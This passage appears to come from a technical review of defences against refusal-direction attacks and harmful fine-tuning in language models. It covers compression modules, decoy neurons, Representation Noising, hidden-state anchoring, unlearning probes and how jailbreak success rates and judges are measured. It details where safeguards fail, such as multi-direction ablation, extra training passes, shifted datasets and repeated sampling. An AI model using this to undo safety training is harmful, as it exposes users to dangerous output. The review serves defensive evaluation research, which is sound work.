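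Perplexity on the model's responses to harmless requests is also a poor guide to helpfulness. The fine-tuned Llama had the lowest perplexity in the table while refusing 99% of those requests, probably because stock refusals are very predictable. The refusal count can also overstate safety. The same model used a refusal phrase in 55% of its answers to harmful requests, but only 35% of its answers were safe, so at least a fifth contained a refusal phrase and were still unsafe.

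The module clearly protected Llama and gave Gemma substantial protection, but it did little for Qwen2. Results were similar on two other sets of harmful requests. Under a second white-box attack on hidden states, Llama refused at least 94% of harmful requests on all three sets, while Qwen2 refused between 43% and 66%.

Teo and colleagues do not explicitly say that they recomputed the attack for each defended model, but they probably did. They say they report scores without the attack so that readers won't think they failed to find an attack direction merely because the model had lost its safety training. That concern makes sense only if they searched for a direction in the defended model. However, they did not redesign the attack for a model that might encode refusal differently.

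The position of the module mattered a great deal. These results are for Llama under attack, with K fixed at 2,048.

| Module placed after layer | Harmful refused | Harmful answered safely or refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 30% |
| 4 | 91% | 95% | 75% |
| 11 | 67% | 55% | 78% |
| 16 | 63% | 61% | 96% |
| 32 (last) | 45% | 48% | 97% |

When placed at the last layer, the module was no better overall than fine-tuning alone. Teo and colleagues suggest that placing it earlier gives the remaining layers more opportunity to adapt to the lost information.

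The loss of capability also varied by model. On the GSM8K mathematics test, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 21.1% and Gemma's from 50.6% to 45.4%. Qwen2's fell much further, from 82.0% to 27.8%, even though the defence gave it very little protection.

The module did not help against jailbreaks. GCG succeeded in 42% of attempts against the original Llama and 43% against Llama with the module.

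### Projection inside attention

The paper's other defence leaves the hidden states at full width and shortens the queries and keys computed from them. It uses the Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform (FJLT), a random projection that approximately preserves distances. The number of dimensions required grows only as (log n)/ε² for n points and a permitted relative error ε in squared distances. The projection also roughly preserves inner products, which attention uses to compare queries with keys.

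Each layer of Llama has 32 attention heads, each with its own queries and keys. The defence projects the queries and keys of one head from 128 dimensions to 64 and leaves the other 31 heads unchanged. Even this is a noticeable disturbance, because a random projection to 64 dimensions typically shifts the inner product of two vectors by at least an eighth of the product of their lengths.

Training uses only the refusals, with a loss that compares the new model's probability p for each token with the original model's probability p₀:

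loss = −Σ (2/βₜ) ln σ(βₜ ln(pₜ/p₀ₜ))

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. When p equals p₀, a token affects training as strongly as it would under ordinary cross-entropy. When p is three times p₀, the token's effect falls to 20% of that level if βₜ is 2, but only to 95% if βₜ is 0.1. Teo and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that, so training does the least to push the probabilities of the second to fifth tokens far above those in the original model.

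Under attack, the projected models refused 94% of harmful requests on Llama, 90% on Gemma and 89% on Qwen2. Models fine-tuned with the same loss but no projection refused 66%, 37% and 14%. The projection was much better than the autoencoder on Qwen2, but it caused over-refusal. Without any attack, the projected models refused 28%, 25% and 12% of harmless requests. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 24.3% to 1.9%, and GCG's success rate against it rose from 42% to 53%.

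The choice of head also changed the results. When a different single head was projected, Llama refused between 55% and 91% of harmful requests under attack. The attack also made it refuse at least 86% of harmless requests, compared with 63% for the head that Teo and colleagues chose.

### What the projection changes

Neither defence reduces the width of the hidden states where the attacker can alter them. The autoencoder works best when placed after the first of 32 layers, and every later layer adds its output to a hidden state with the full width of 4,096. The FJLT does not narrow the hidden states. The complexity bound depends on this width, so it cannot explain the protection.

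A better candidate is the loss of linear separability. Probes trained to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts were less accurate on the defended Llama and Gemma models than on the originals. In plots of Llama's hidden states, the autoencoder left truthfulness and emotion in separate clusters but mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones. The plots are weaker evidence than the probes, because a plot of two directions can miss a separation that exists in others. For the original Gemma, harmful and harmless prompts looked mixed in two directions but became separable when Teo and colleagues added a third.

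A linear projection would not normally cause this by itself. If an invertible matrix A turns x into Ax, the direction A⁻ᵀw scores Ax exactly as w scored x. A projection to fewer dimensions can destroy a separation only if it removes the directions along which the groups differ. The FJLT should preserve well-separated clusters because it preserves distances. More likely, the module disturbs the model and retraining then rebuilds refusal in a less linear form. This would also explain why an early module works best, as it leaves more layers to rebuild.

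A module with K = D, trained in the same way, would show whether the defence depends on reducing the dimension or whether any disturbance to the hidden states would work as well. The paper does not include this control, and none of its ablations varies K for the autoencoder. Separability does not fully explain the results, because on Qwen2 probe accuracy fell only slightly under both defences, yet the FJLT resisted the attack and the autoencoder mostly did not.

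The defended Llama still carries information about harmfulness, since it refused every harmful request and no harmless ones when nobody attacked it. The defence makes this information harder to exploit with one linear direction, but an attacker could use several directions or a nonlinear method. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* that several directions jointly control safety behaviour in Llama 3 8B, so testing against a single direction may understate what an attacker can do.

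### Decoys instead of compression

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, defend against the same kind of attack without compressing anything. Their method leaves the refusal mechanism in place and misleads an attacker who tries to locate it. It rewrites a few little-used neurons in the MLPs so that each measures how strongly the hidden state points in the refusal direction, a number a, and adds a decoy in an unrelated direction u:

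decoy = s·βa²·σ(βa)·u

The constants s and β set the decoy's strength. With both at 1, the decoy has size 8.6 when a = 3 and 0.4 when a = −3, so it appears mainly on harmful prompts. An attacker who compares harmful with harmless prompts then finds the decoy and removes it instead of refusal.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on the overlap between the attacker's direction and the refusal direction. In the difference the attacker measures, the decoy contributes d, everything else contributes at most m, and the refusal part of that remainder is q. If d exceeds m, the overlap is at most q/(d − m). With d = 10, m = 2 and q = 1.5, the limit is 0.19, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a shared direction. They assume that the decoy is exactly perpendicular to refusal and that the attacker measures only once.

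On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reduced the standard attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%. The model still answered 91.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 94.8%. Each optimisation run takes about two minutes on one GPU and needs 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The method also reduced GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7%, whereas the autoencoder had no effect on GCG in Teo and colleagues' test of Llama-2.

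The protection weakens against more extensive attacks. Removing 16 directions at once succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 4% for removing one. An attacker who re-measured the model over eight rounds succeeded in 65% of attempts against a version of the defence with more varied decoys, compared with 58% against the best trained defence in the same test. An automated tool that edits the weights succeeded in 18% of attempts after 200 trials, compared with 88.7% without the defence.

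Muhamed and colleagues also tried several purely linear defences. Attackers defeated them in 68% to 92% of attempts by recomputing the refusal direction on the defended model. This fits the view that a linear change only moves the refusal direction, and that protection requires a nonlinear change.

Their threat model assumes that the attacker cannot obtain the original model and does not fine-tune the defended one. The autoencoder and the FJLT also depend on the first assumption, which is reasonable if the developer adds the defence before release. However, the undefended versions of all the models in these tests are already public.

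## Removing harmful information so that fine-tuning cannot restore it

Narrow modules and decoys depend on the attacker leaving the weights unchanged. To resist harmful fine-tuning, a defender can instead try to remove the harmful information before releasing the model, so that further training cannot restore it.

This turns the information bottleneck objective round. Normally the hidden state Z should keep whatever predicts the answer Y. Here Z should lose whatever predicts a harmful output Yₕ, while still keeping what predicts a harmless output Yₛ:

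minimise αI(X;Z) + βI(Z;Yₕ) on harmful text and −I(Z;Yₛ) on harmless text

### Erasing and suppressing

Training that stops a model from stating a fact may have erased the fact from the model's hidden states. They then carry no information about it, so no method can recover it from them. But the training may have only suppressed the fact, so that the hidden states still carry it and the output layer doesn't use it. A different decoder may then recover it.

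Fine-tuning makes erasure harder because it changes the weights that compute the hidden states. A fact missing from the hidden states can return during fine-tuning if the weights still store it. If the model needed as much training to relearn the fact as a model that never knew it, that would be strong evidence of erasure.

### Representation Noising

Representation Noising (Rosati et al., 2024) was an early attempt to protect released weights in this way and is now mainly of historical interest. The defender retrains the model once and has no control over it afterwards. The defence succeeds if an attacker needs more training than their resources allow, and the model keeps its abilities and can still learn harmless tasks.

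The theoretical argument estimates how likely training is to carry a model from its current weights θ₀ to weights θ* that do well on harmful text:

P(θ₀ → θ*) ≈ exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)) × reachability

How easily fine-tuning can restore harmful behaviour depends partly on the gradients of the loss on harmful text along the possible training paths. Rosati and colleagues claim that fine-tuning is least likely to restore it when I(X;Z), the mutual information between the harmful input X and the hidden state Z, is lowest. By the data-processing inequality, a hidden state with little information about the harmful input also has little about the harmful output.

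The proof has gaps. A higher starting loss is supposed to reduce the probability, but as written it increases the first factor. If L(θ*) is 1, raising L(θ₀) from 2 to 4 makes the factor about 7.4 times larger. The proof also assumes that a higher loss indicates less information, but a model that confidently predicts the opposite of each flip of a fair coin has a very high loss and still holds the full bit of information about the flip. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

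The training loss has three terms:

loss = harmless loss + α · noise loss − β · harmful loss

The harmless loss is the usual cross-entropy on safe answers, and it protects the model's ordinary abilities.

The harmful loss has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. The method computes this loss at every layer by converting that layer's output directly into token probabilities. Because the loss can grow without limit and outweigh the other losses, the method uses its logarithm, which reduces its influence on training as it rises.

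The noise loss is meant to make hidden states on harmful text look like Gaussian noise. If every input X produced the same noise distribution, the hidden state Z would reveal nothing about X. But an ordinary model gives one fixed hidden state for each input, so Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy to compare a batch of hidden states with a batch of noise samples. Matching the noise across a batch is a much weaker requirement, because Z can meet it and still reveal X. For example, if X is itself a standard normal number, the copy Z = X matches the noise perfectly and loses no information.

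The noise loss compares noise only with each layer's MLP output before the residual connection adds it, not with the full hidden state. It also skips the tokens that each harmful example shares with its paired refusal, including the question. The method therefore mostly changes how the model represents harmful answers rather than harmful questions.

The paper swaps α and β between its formula and its algorithm, so it is unclear which of the two terms had the larger weight at the reported values of α = 1 and β = 0.001.

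### What the fine-tuning tests found

The main test repeated the attack that had undone Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training, using 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. The table gives average harmfulness scores at the lowest and highest of the three learning rates. The original model scored 0.05.

| Model before the attack | Lowest rate, 1,000 | Lowest rate, 10,000 | Highest rate, 1,000 | Highest rate, 10,000 |
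|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Random weights | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Defended without the noise loss | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Representation Noising | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The noise loss matters, since without it the defence failed against the stronger attacks. The defence had little effect on ordinary performance. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

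The row for random weights makes it harder to explain the result as erasure. A model with random weights starts with no information to erase, yet after training on 10,000 examples it imitated harmful answers well enough to score above 0.8. The defended model scored far lower, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The defence must also have made this kind of text harder to learn. At two other learning rates, the attack left the defended model unable to write fluently, so it scored zero. That also hinders an attacker, but it is weak evidence about what information remains in the model.

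In these tests the defender trained on the same examples as the attacker. A fairer test withheld five categories of harm from the defence and used them for the attack. The defended model scored at most 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model. The withheld examples still came from BeaverTails, the same dataset used for the defence.

### Why the lower layers matter

Rosati and colleagues repeated the defence while holding some layers fixed. When they froze the lowest layers, 0 to 10, the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73, about the same as a model with no defence. Freezing layers 10 to 20 gave 0.13 against the weakest attack and about 0.55 against the two stronger ones. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

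This suggests that a defence confined to the upper layers is shallow, because the lower layers still compute what is needed for a harmful answer and the attacker has to repair only the top of the network. The version without the noise loss is consistent with this, since it changed the last layers most.

Freezing only the last layer raised the score to 0.67 against 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include that layer, gave 0.13. This difference doesn't fit the other results and may be chance variation between training runs.

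Rosati and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless text using the model's hidden states. The probes were less accurate on the defended model, and attacking it did not restore their accuracy. They present this as evidence that the defence removed harmful information. But a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of hidden-state values can detect harmfulness, not whether the content of harmful answers is gone.

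### Where it fails

The defence broke down when the attacker moved slightly outside the conditions of the main tests. With the same 10,000 examples and a higher learning rate, the score reached 0.74. Making two passes through the data instead of one also broke the defence at the highest of the original learning rates. At that rate, the defence survived three passes with one random seed but failed on the first pass with another.

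Attacks that used a different dataset did more damage. An attack with 100 examples based on HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, raised the score to 0.74, compared with 0.06 for 100 examples from BeaverTails. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defence reduced the score from 0.74 to 0.01. A defence trained on BeaverTails also failed to stop the model from learning to write toxic text, and the weakest such attack was more effective on the defended model (0.63) than on the undefended one (0.40).

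Another attack used only ten examples, none of them harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, it raised the original model's harmfulness from 1.02 to 4.2 and the defended model's from 1.03 to 3.4. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence, although the increase in the defended model was still about three-quarters of that in the original.

One hundred examples can hardly teach a model a broad range of harmful knowledge from scratch. Much of that knowledge probably survived in the weights, and the defence mainly made it harder to recover by fine-tuning on familiar examples.

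Later work also suggests that short tests overstate how long such defences last. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) took models protected by several other defences and fine-tuned them for up to 50 passes through the data. Within ten passes, more than 30% of the answers to harmful questions were harmful, and some defences failed by the fifth pass. They argue that Representation Noising has the same underlying weakness, but did not test it. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared defences that act before, during and after fine-tuning. Defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

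### Holding the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues attribute these failures to redundancy. A large model has so many adjustable weights that there is usually another way to train it to produce harmful answers. In one experiment they penalised movement away from the original weights. The share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, although the distance from the original weights only went from 0.90 to 0.88. Penalising changes in the hidden states across all layers failed in much the same way.

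Their alternative is to control the last hidden state, h, from which the model chooses the next token. Each token t has a fixed vector wₜ, and its score is

score(t) = h · wₜ

The model cannot bypass this step, so no matter how its earlier layers change, it selects a harmful token only if h points sufficiently towards that token's vector. Lu and colleagues call this a geometric bottleneck.

The defence is for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. Before training, the company runs the original model on a few harmful questions, called anchors, and stores the last hidden state for each, h₀. During training it adds a penalty for moving away from these stored values:

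loss = cross-entropy on the customer's data + λ · average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the anchors

The main tests used eight anchors and λ = 50.

The last hidden state, h, is a bottleneck only in the sense that all computation must pass through it. It can hold thousands of times more information than choosing a token requires, and the penalty doesn't reduce that capacity. The penalty keeps h from changing on a few chosen prompts and leaves it unconstrained on the rest.

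The formal protection is therefore small. If h equals h₀ on an anchor, the model will start its answer to that question with the same token as before. The penalty does not cover the hidden states that determine later tokens, or any question outside the anchors. Protection against other harmful questions depends on generalisation, which was very good in the tests.

The table gives averages over four customer tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful examples making up 10% of the training data.

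| Defence | Harmful answers | Performance on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 78.1% |
| Vaccine | 62.5% | 73.3% |
| Booster | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepAlign | 25.1% | 76.0% |
| Holding the last hidden state | 5.7% | 78.2% |

A single anchor reduced the rate of harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6% on one of these tasks. Raising the harmful share of the data to 30% had little effect on Llama or Qwen2.5. On Gemma the rate reached 10.3%, slightly above the 10% limit the paper claims for all three models. With eight anchors, training took only about 7% longer.

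The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was applied. It left 76.8% of answers harmful at layer 2 and 55.9% at layer 30, but only 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Applying it at the last layer works best because any trainable layer above the penalty can undo its effect.

This is the opposite of Representation Noising, which depended on the lowest layers. That method changes the model once, and the attacker can then retrain every layer, so a change near the top is easy to undo. Lu and colleagues' penalty applies throughout training and can let the lower layers change freely.

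Lu and colleagues explain why a single anchor works by showing that harmful questions lie close together in the last hidden state. The average squared distance from the anchor was 2.5 for harmful questions and 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts came from a film-review classification task, so they differed from the anchor in form and subject as well as in harmfulness. Harmless questions about alarming subjects might lie much closer to the anchor, and none of the four customer tasks was designed to test for over-refusal.

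The method suppresses harmful answers but is not designed to erase the knowledge behind them. Lu and colleagues state that it depends on the original model's safety training and does not address jailbreaks. It also works only when the company runs the training. The attackers in these tests did not adapt their data to the defence.

### What hidden states keep after unlearning

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) study unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen content while keeping the rest. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, they examine whether unlearning erases that content or only suppresses it.

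In their analysis, S is a sensitive fact, C is the text so far, R is the final hidden state and Ŷ is the next token. The output layer turns R into a score for every token. Only differences between scores affect the token probabilities, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Suppose that moving R by one unit along a direction v adds nearly the same amount to every score, with a deviation of at most ε. A fact stored along v will then hardly affect the output:

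I(S;Ŷ|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Here μ is the average position along v for a given fact. The hidden state can still reveal the fact to another reader:

I(S;R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

τ² is the variance of random noise around μ, and N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals its variance if μ is Gaussian. For a Gaussian μ with variance 9, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the output reveals at most 0.09 nats while the hidden state holds at least 1.15. Changing only the output layer can bring ε down to zero, and the second bound stays the same.

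The theorem assumes noise that is independent of both the text and the fact, but an ordinary model has no such noise because it computes R deterministically from the text. The two bounds also aren't directly comparable, because only the first assumes the preceding text is known. The basic point, that an output layer can ignore a direction that a different reader uses, does not depend on the theorem.

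To test whether this happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer on the hidden states at each layer of models that had undergone unlearning. They trained it on 80% of the supposedly forgotten questions and answers and tested it on the other 20%. This probe generates a full answer, which is harder than classifying a text or choosing among four options.

The tests covered TOFU, a set of questions about 20 invented authors; MUSE-News, a set of news articles; and WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biology. On all three, probes on the hidden states of most models recovered more information than the models' answers contained. In one example from the news set, a model gave the wrong year for an event, while a probe on layer 28 gave the right one.

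The type of probe changed the ranking of methods. The unlearning method RMU pushes hidden states on the unwanted text towards one random vector, so it closely resembles Representation Noising. On WMDP-Bio, RMU looked best in multiple-choice tests and had also done well with linear probes, but it leaked more than competing methods under the new probe.

The size of the leak is uncertain because the experiment lacks a control model that never saw the material. Each probe's training and test questions came from the same set of 400 questions about 20 authors, so the probe could have learned something about an author from a training question and used it to answer a test question. Running the same probe on a control model would show how much of the recovered information came from the hidden states.

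### Training against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a repair called PARS, which trains probes at four layers while the model is unlearning. The probes learn to recover the unwanted text, and the model learns to make them fail:

loss = forgetting loss + a · loss on text to keep − b · average loss of the best probes

The table compares it with NPO, the unlearning method it adds the probes to. Lower scores mean less leakage. Relearning consists of 75 training steps on a small part of the forgotten material.

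| Test | Original model | NPO | NPO with PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, facts in answers | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, after relearning | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| TOFU, across 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| News, word-for-word recall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| News, the same after relearning | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| News, facts recalled after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| News, across 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |

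PARS helps on the news articles, but a short period of relearning still brings back much of the text. On TOFU, it has no advantage over NPO after relearning. The paper's claims are stronger than these results support. It describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect and reports that PARS reduced word-for-word recall after relearning by 61% compared with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. However, its table gives 41.3 for SAM and 26.8 for PARS, a reduction of 35%.

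PARS makes the information harder to recover but does not erase it. Training against a probe guarantees only that this probe fails, as the fresh-attacker experiment on residual adapters showed. The relearning results also suggest that the information remains, since 75 steps on a small sample could not have taught the model articles it had forgotten. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on hazardous biology, so how well it would work on dangerous knowledge is unknown.

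### Training for statistical independence

PINT replaces the trained probe with a direct measure of dependence. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, start from the observation that a model can recite a memorised text only if its final hidden state depends on the next token. They measure that dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For m positions in the text to be forgotten,

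HSIC = tr(KHLH) / m²

K records how similar each pair of hidden states is, and L records whether each pair of next tokens is the same. H subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal. The result is high when similar hidden states lead to the same token. With suitable similarity measures, the true value is zero only if the hidden states and next tokens are independent, which is also when their mutual information is zero.

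A toy case has four positions, two followed by token A and two by token B. The similarity between two hidden states is 1 if they are alike and 0 otherwise.

| Hidden states that are alike | HSIC |
|---|---|
| The two before A, and the two before B | 0.25 |
| Two pairs, each with one A and one B | 0 |
| All four | 0 |

RMU is designed to produce the last row, in which all the hidden states collapse together. PINT also allows the middle row, in which hidden states can still differ between positions as long as the differences carry no information about the next token. PINT's loss is a penalty for changing the hidden states on text to keep, plus λ times the HSIC on the unwanted text.

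Shkabrii and colleagues tested the benefit of this flexibility with 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university subject. The model had to forget the occupations of 256 of them but remember their subjects. PINT and RMU both reduced accuracy on the occupations almost to chance. Accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 97% with PINT and to 19% with RMU.

They also prove a limit on how much forgotten text a model can reproduce:

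share of tokens predicted correctly − share expected by guessing ≤ C√HSIC

C measures how sharply the predictions change between similar hidden states. In the experiments, both the bound and the measured memorisation fell as λ increased. But C describes the model's own predictions. A more complex predictor could have a larger C and recover more from the same hidden states, so a small HSIC protects less than an HSIC of zero would.

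PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and usefulness across eight benchmarks and about 2,400 settings for all methods combined, scoring 0.95 out of 1 compared with 0.90 for the best alternative. The largest gap was in a test that adds random noise to some training examples and later checks whether the model still shows traces of it. PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91% of the model's original performance, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

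The method also worked on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. Information from the news articles was harder to remove, and with every method the model lost at least a third of its usefulness before it answered questions about the articles as poorly as a model that had never seen them.

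The evidence on PINT's hidden states is weaker. Shkabrii and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary text and used them to predict the forgotten tokens. The probes recovered less from PINT than from any other method. But RMU had also looked good under linear probes, and it no longer did when Reisizadeh and colleagues used a probe that writes full answers.

PINT also enforces independence only at the final layer, so earlier layers may keep all of the harmful information. An attacker who can retrain the upper layers might get the model to use that information in its output again, much as an attacker can undo a shallow version of Representation Noising. The low cybersecurity score does not show that the information is gone, because a model can fail multiple-choice questions while its hidden states still hold the answers.

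Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are imperfect measures of forgetting and that passing them does not prove the information cannot be recovered. They also leave open how PINT affects a model's safety training. Their noise test is the best evidence of removal among these methods because it checks for traces of the training data, not just for missing answers. However, the test uses artificial noise, and the results for hazardous knowledge show only that the model no longer selects the right answers.

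## How protection and its cost are measured

Most of the results given so far for jailbreak defences are attack success rates. These depend partly on how researchers produce and judge a model's answers, so the same attack on the same model can give very different rates. They also don't measure how much a defence reduces the model's usefulness to ordinary users, which needs separate tests.

### How an attack success rate is produced

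A test has five parts:

1. The researchers choose a set of harmful requests.
2. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts.
3. The model answers, with a temperature setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is.
4. A judge, which can be a rule, a classifier or another language model, scores each answer.
5. A threshold turns the score into success or failure.

The attack success rate is usually the share of requests with at least one successful answer, so it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 1%, where the chance rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90.

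Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each failed answer, independently of the others, it will pass at least one of 100 failed answers 99.4% of the time.

The number of answers allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In one test on Vicuna, an attack with up to 25 answers per request succeeded on 64% of requests, and another with a single answer succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks at most five answers, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. This change also narrowed the first attack's search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

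Repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer without any attack. Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to 50 plain harmful requests when asked each one once. With 100 answers per request, sampled at the default temperature of a common program for running models, a content judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. An informal manual check found about 42%.

Papers also set widely different thresholds for counting an attack as successful. Under *StrongREJECT*, a published set of scoring instructions, a refusal scores zero, and other answers are rated from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) they are. Their score is (s + c − 2)/8, and Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a successful attack. An answer rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count, but one rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and does. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness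 Across Operational States* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Its GPT-4 judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a successful attack, so a 9 is recorded as blocked.

### Refusal phrases and content

The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases, like the one Liu and colleagues used. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases and also requires an answer of at least ten characters, but a line of random words would pass that test. Phrase lists can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* includes "As an" and "I do not", which could easily occur in a full harmful answer.

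Here is how the two kinds of judge would score six invented answers to a harmful request.

| Answer | Judged by refusal phrases | Judged by content |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Blocked | Blocked |
| Repeats the request and stops | Success | Blocked |
| Garbled words | Success | Blocked |
| General safety advice | Success | Blocked |
| Apologises for its length, then answers in full | Blocked | Success |
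| Answers in full | Success | Success |

The attack success rate is 67% by phrases and 33% by content, and the judges agree on only one of the successes.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. One attack, with four attempts per request, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when judged by refusal phrases but 2.7% when judged by content. It ranked first by phrases and last by content. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed only restated the request. A third judge, a trained classifier, put this attack's success rate at 62.7%, but it put another attack's rate at 0%, compared with 37.3% from the content judge. The study has no human labels for these answers, so it cannot establish how often each judge was wrong.

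The choice of judge matters especially for compression defences, because a damaged prompt or hidden state can make a model write nonsense. A phrase list counts nonsense as a successful attack, which understates the protection. A content judge counts it as a blocked attack, so a model too damaged to write a sentence would get a perfect safety score. Distinguishing such a model from a safe one requires testing it on harmless requests and scoring whether its answers are useful.

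### JailMeter and agreement with people

Jailbreaks often leave a lot of irrelevant material in an answer, and this can mislead a language model that reads the whole text. *JailMeter*, the judge based on the bottleneck principle, therefore compresses the answer before judging it:

1. A language model splits the answer into short passages.
2. It selects those that bear on the original question.
3. Two more calls to the model score the selection for relevance and conciseness, from 0 to 1, and explain the scores.
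4. The model revises the selection until its quality stops improving.
5. A final call reads only the question and the selected passages. It reports a success if they show that the answer understood the request and met it completely.

The quality score resembles the information bottleneck objective:

quality = relevance − β(1 − conciseness)

With β = 0.5, a selection that scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for conciseness has a quality of 0.6. If shortening it changes those scores to 0.85 and 0.9, the quality rises to 0.8. A language model assigns these scores by judgement, and they do not estimate mutual information. Values of β from 0 to 1 gave similar accuracy, probably because the written explanations guide the revisions and the score only determines when revision stops.

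The developers tested JailMeter on 330 answers that contained no refusal phrases. People had labelled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. JailMeter matched 97.3% of the human labels. The final step alone matched 87.9%, and adding one round of selection raised this to 90.9%, so the compression seems to help. The human labels also look consistent. Three people who each labelled 100 of the answers had an agreement score of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

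Each judge's published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to calculate the attack success rate it would have reported for these answers. The values in the phrase-list row follow from how the developers built the set.

| Judge | Attack success rate | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | – |
| Phrase list | 100% | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 29% |
| HarmBench, as a prompted judge | 34% | 80% |
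| *StrongREJECT* | 8% | 81% |
| Phrase filter and Llama Guard | 0% | 78% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 97% |

Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, detected none of the 73 successes but still matched 78% of the labels, because 78% of the answers were failures. Teo and colleagues measured safety with a later version, Llama Guard 2, so their figures may be too favourable.

JailMeter did less well in an independent comparison. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same 330 answers and on another set of 400. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, came first on both sets. On JailMeter's own set, JADES agreed with 95.2% of the labels and StrongREJECT with 93.0%. HarmBench came third, so JailMeter was fourth at best.

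Much of the disagreement between judges probably comes from the language model each one uses. With GPT-4o-mini, *StrongREJECT* detected only 26% of the successful attacks in JailMeter's test, but Mu's results imply that it detected at least 74% with a different model. JailMeter's own accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.2% when its developers replaced GPT-4o-mini with the more capable GPT-4o. Interpreting a judge's score therefore requires knowing which model it used as well as which method.

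JailMeter also counts an incomplete harmful answer as a failed attack, whereas Mu counts partly successful attacks as successes in the set of 400. A defence that removed half of a dangerous answer could therefore get full credit under JailMeter's rule and none under Mu's.

JailMeter needs about ten model calls and 54 seconds for each answer. A smaller model trained to imitate it takes 19 seconds and matches 95.2% of the labels. Phrase lists remain common because they are instant and free, but *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that their results correlated poorly with human judgements.

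### The harmful requests

AdvBench and HarmBench are two widely used sets of harmful requests. AdvBench is the source of IBProtector's attacks, and HarmBench also provides its own judges. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that requests in both sets rely on obvious trigger words. Without those words, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

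Such requests may be unusually easy for IBProtector, which relies on the model recognising harmful words in the masked prompt.

Repeated requests are another problem. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school mathematics problems. At that same threshold, only 16% of HarmBench's requests were duplicates.

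Duplicates reduce the effective sample size and can leak test material into training. If Liu and colleagues split AdvBench at random between training and testing, about a third or more of IBProtector's test requests probably had a near copy in the training data.

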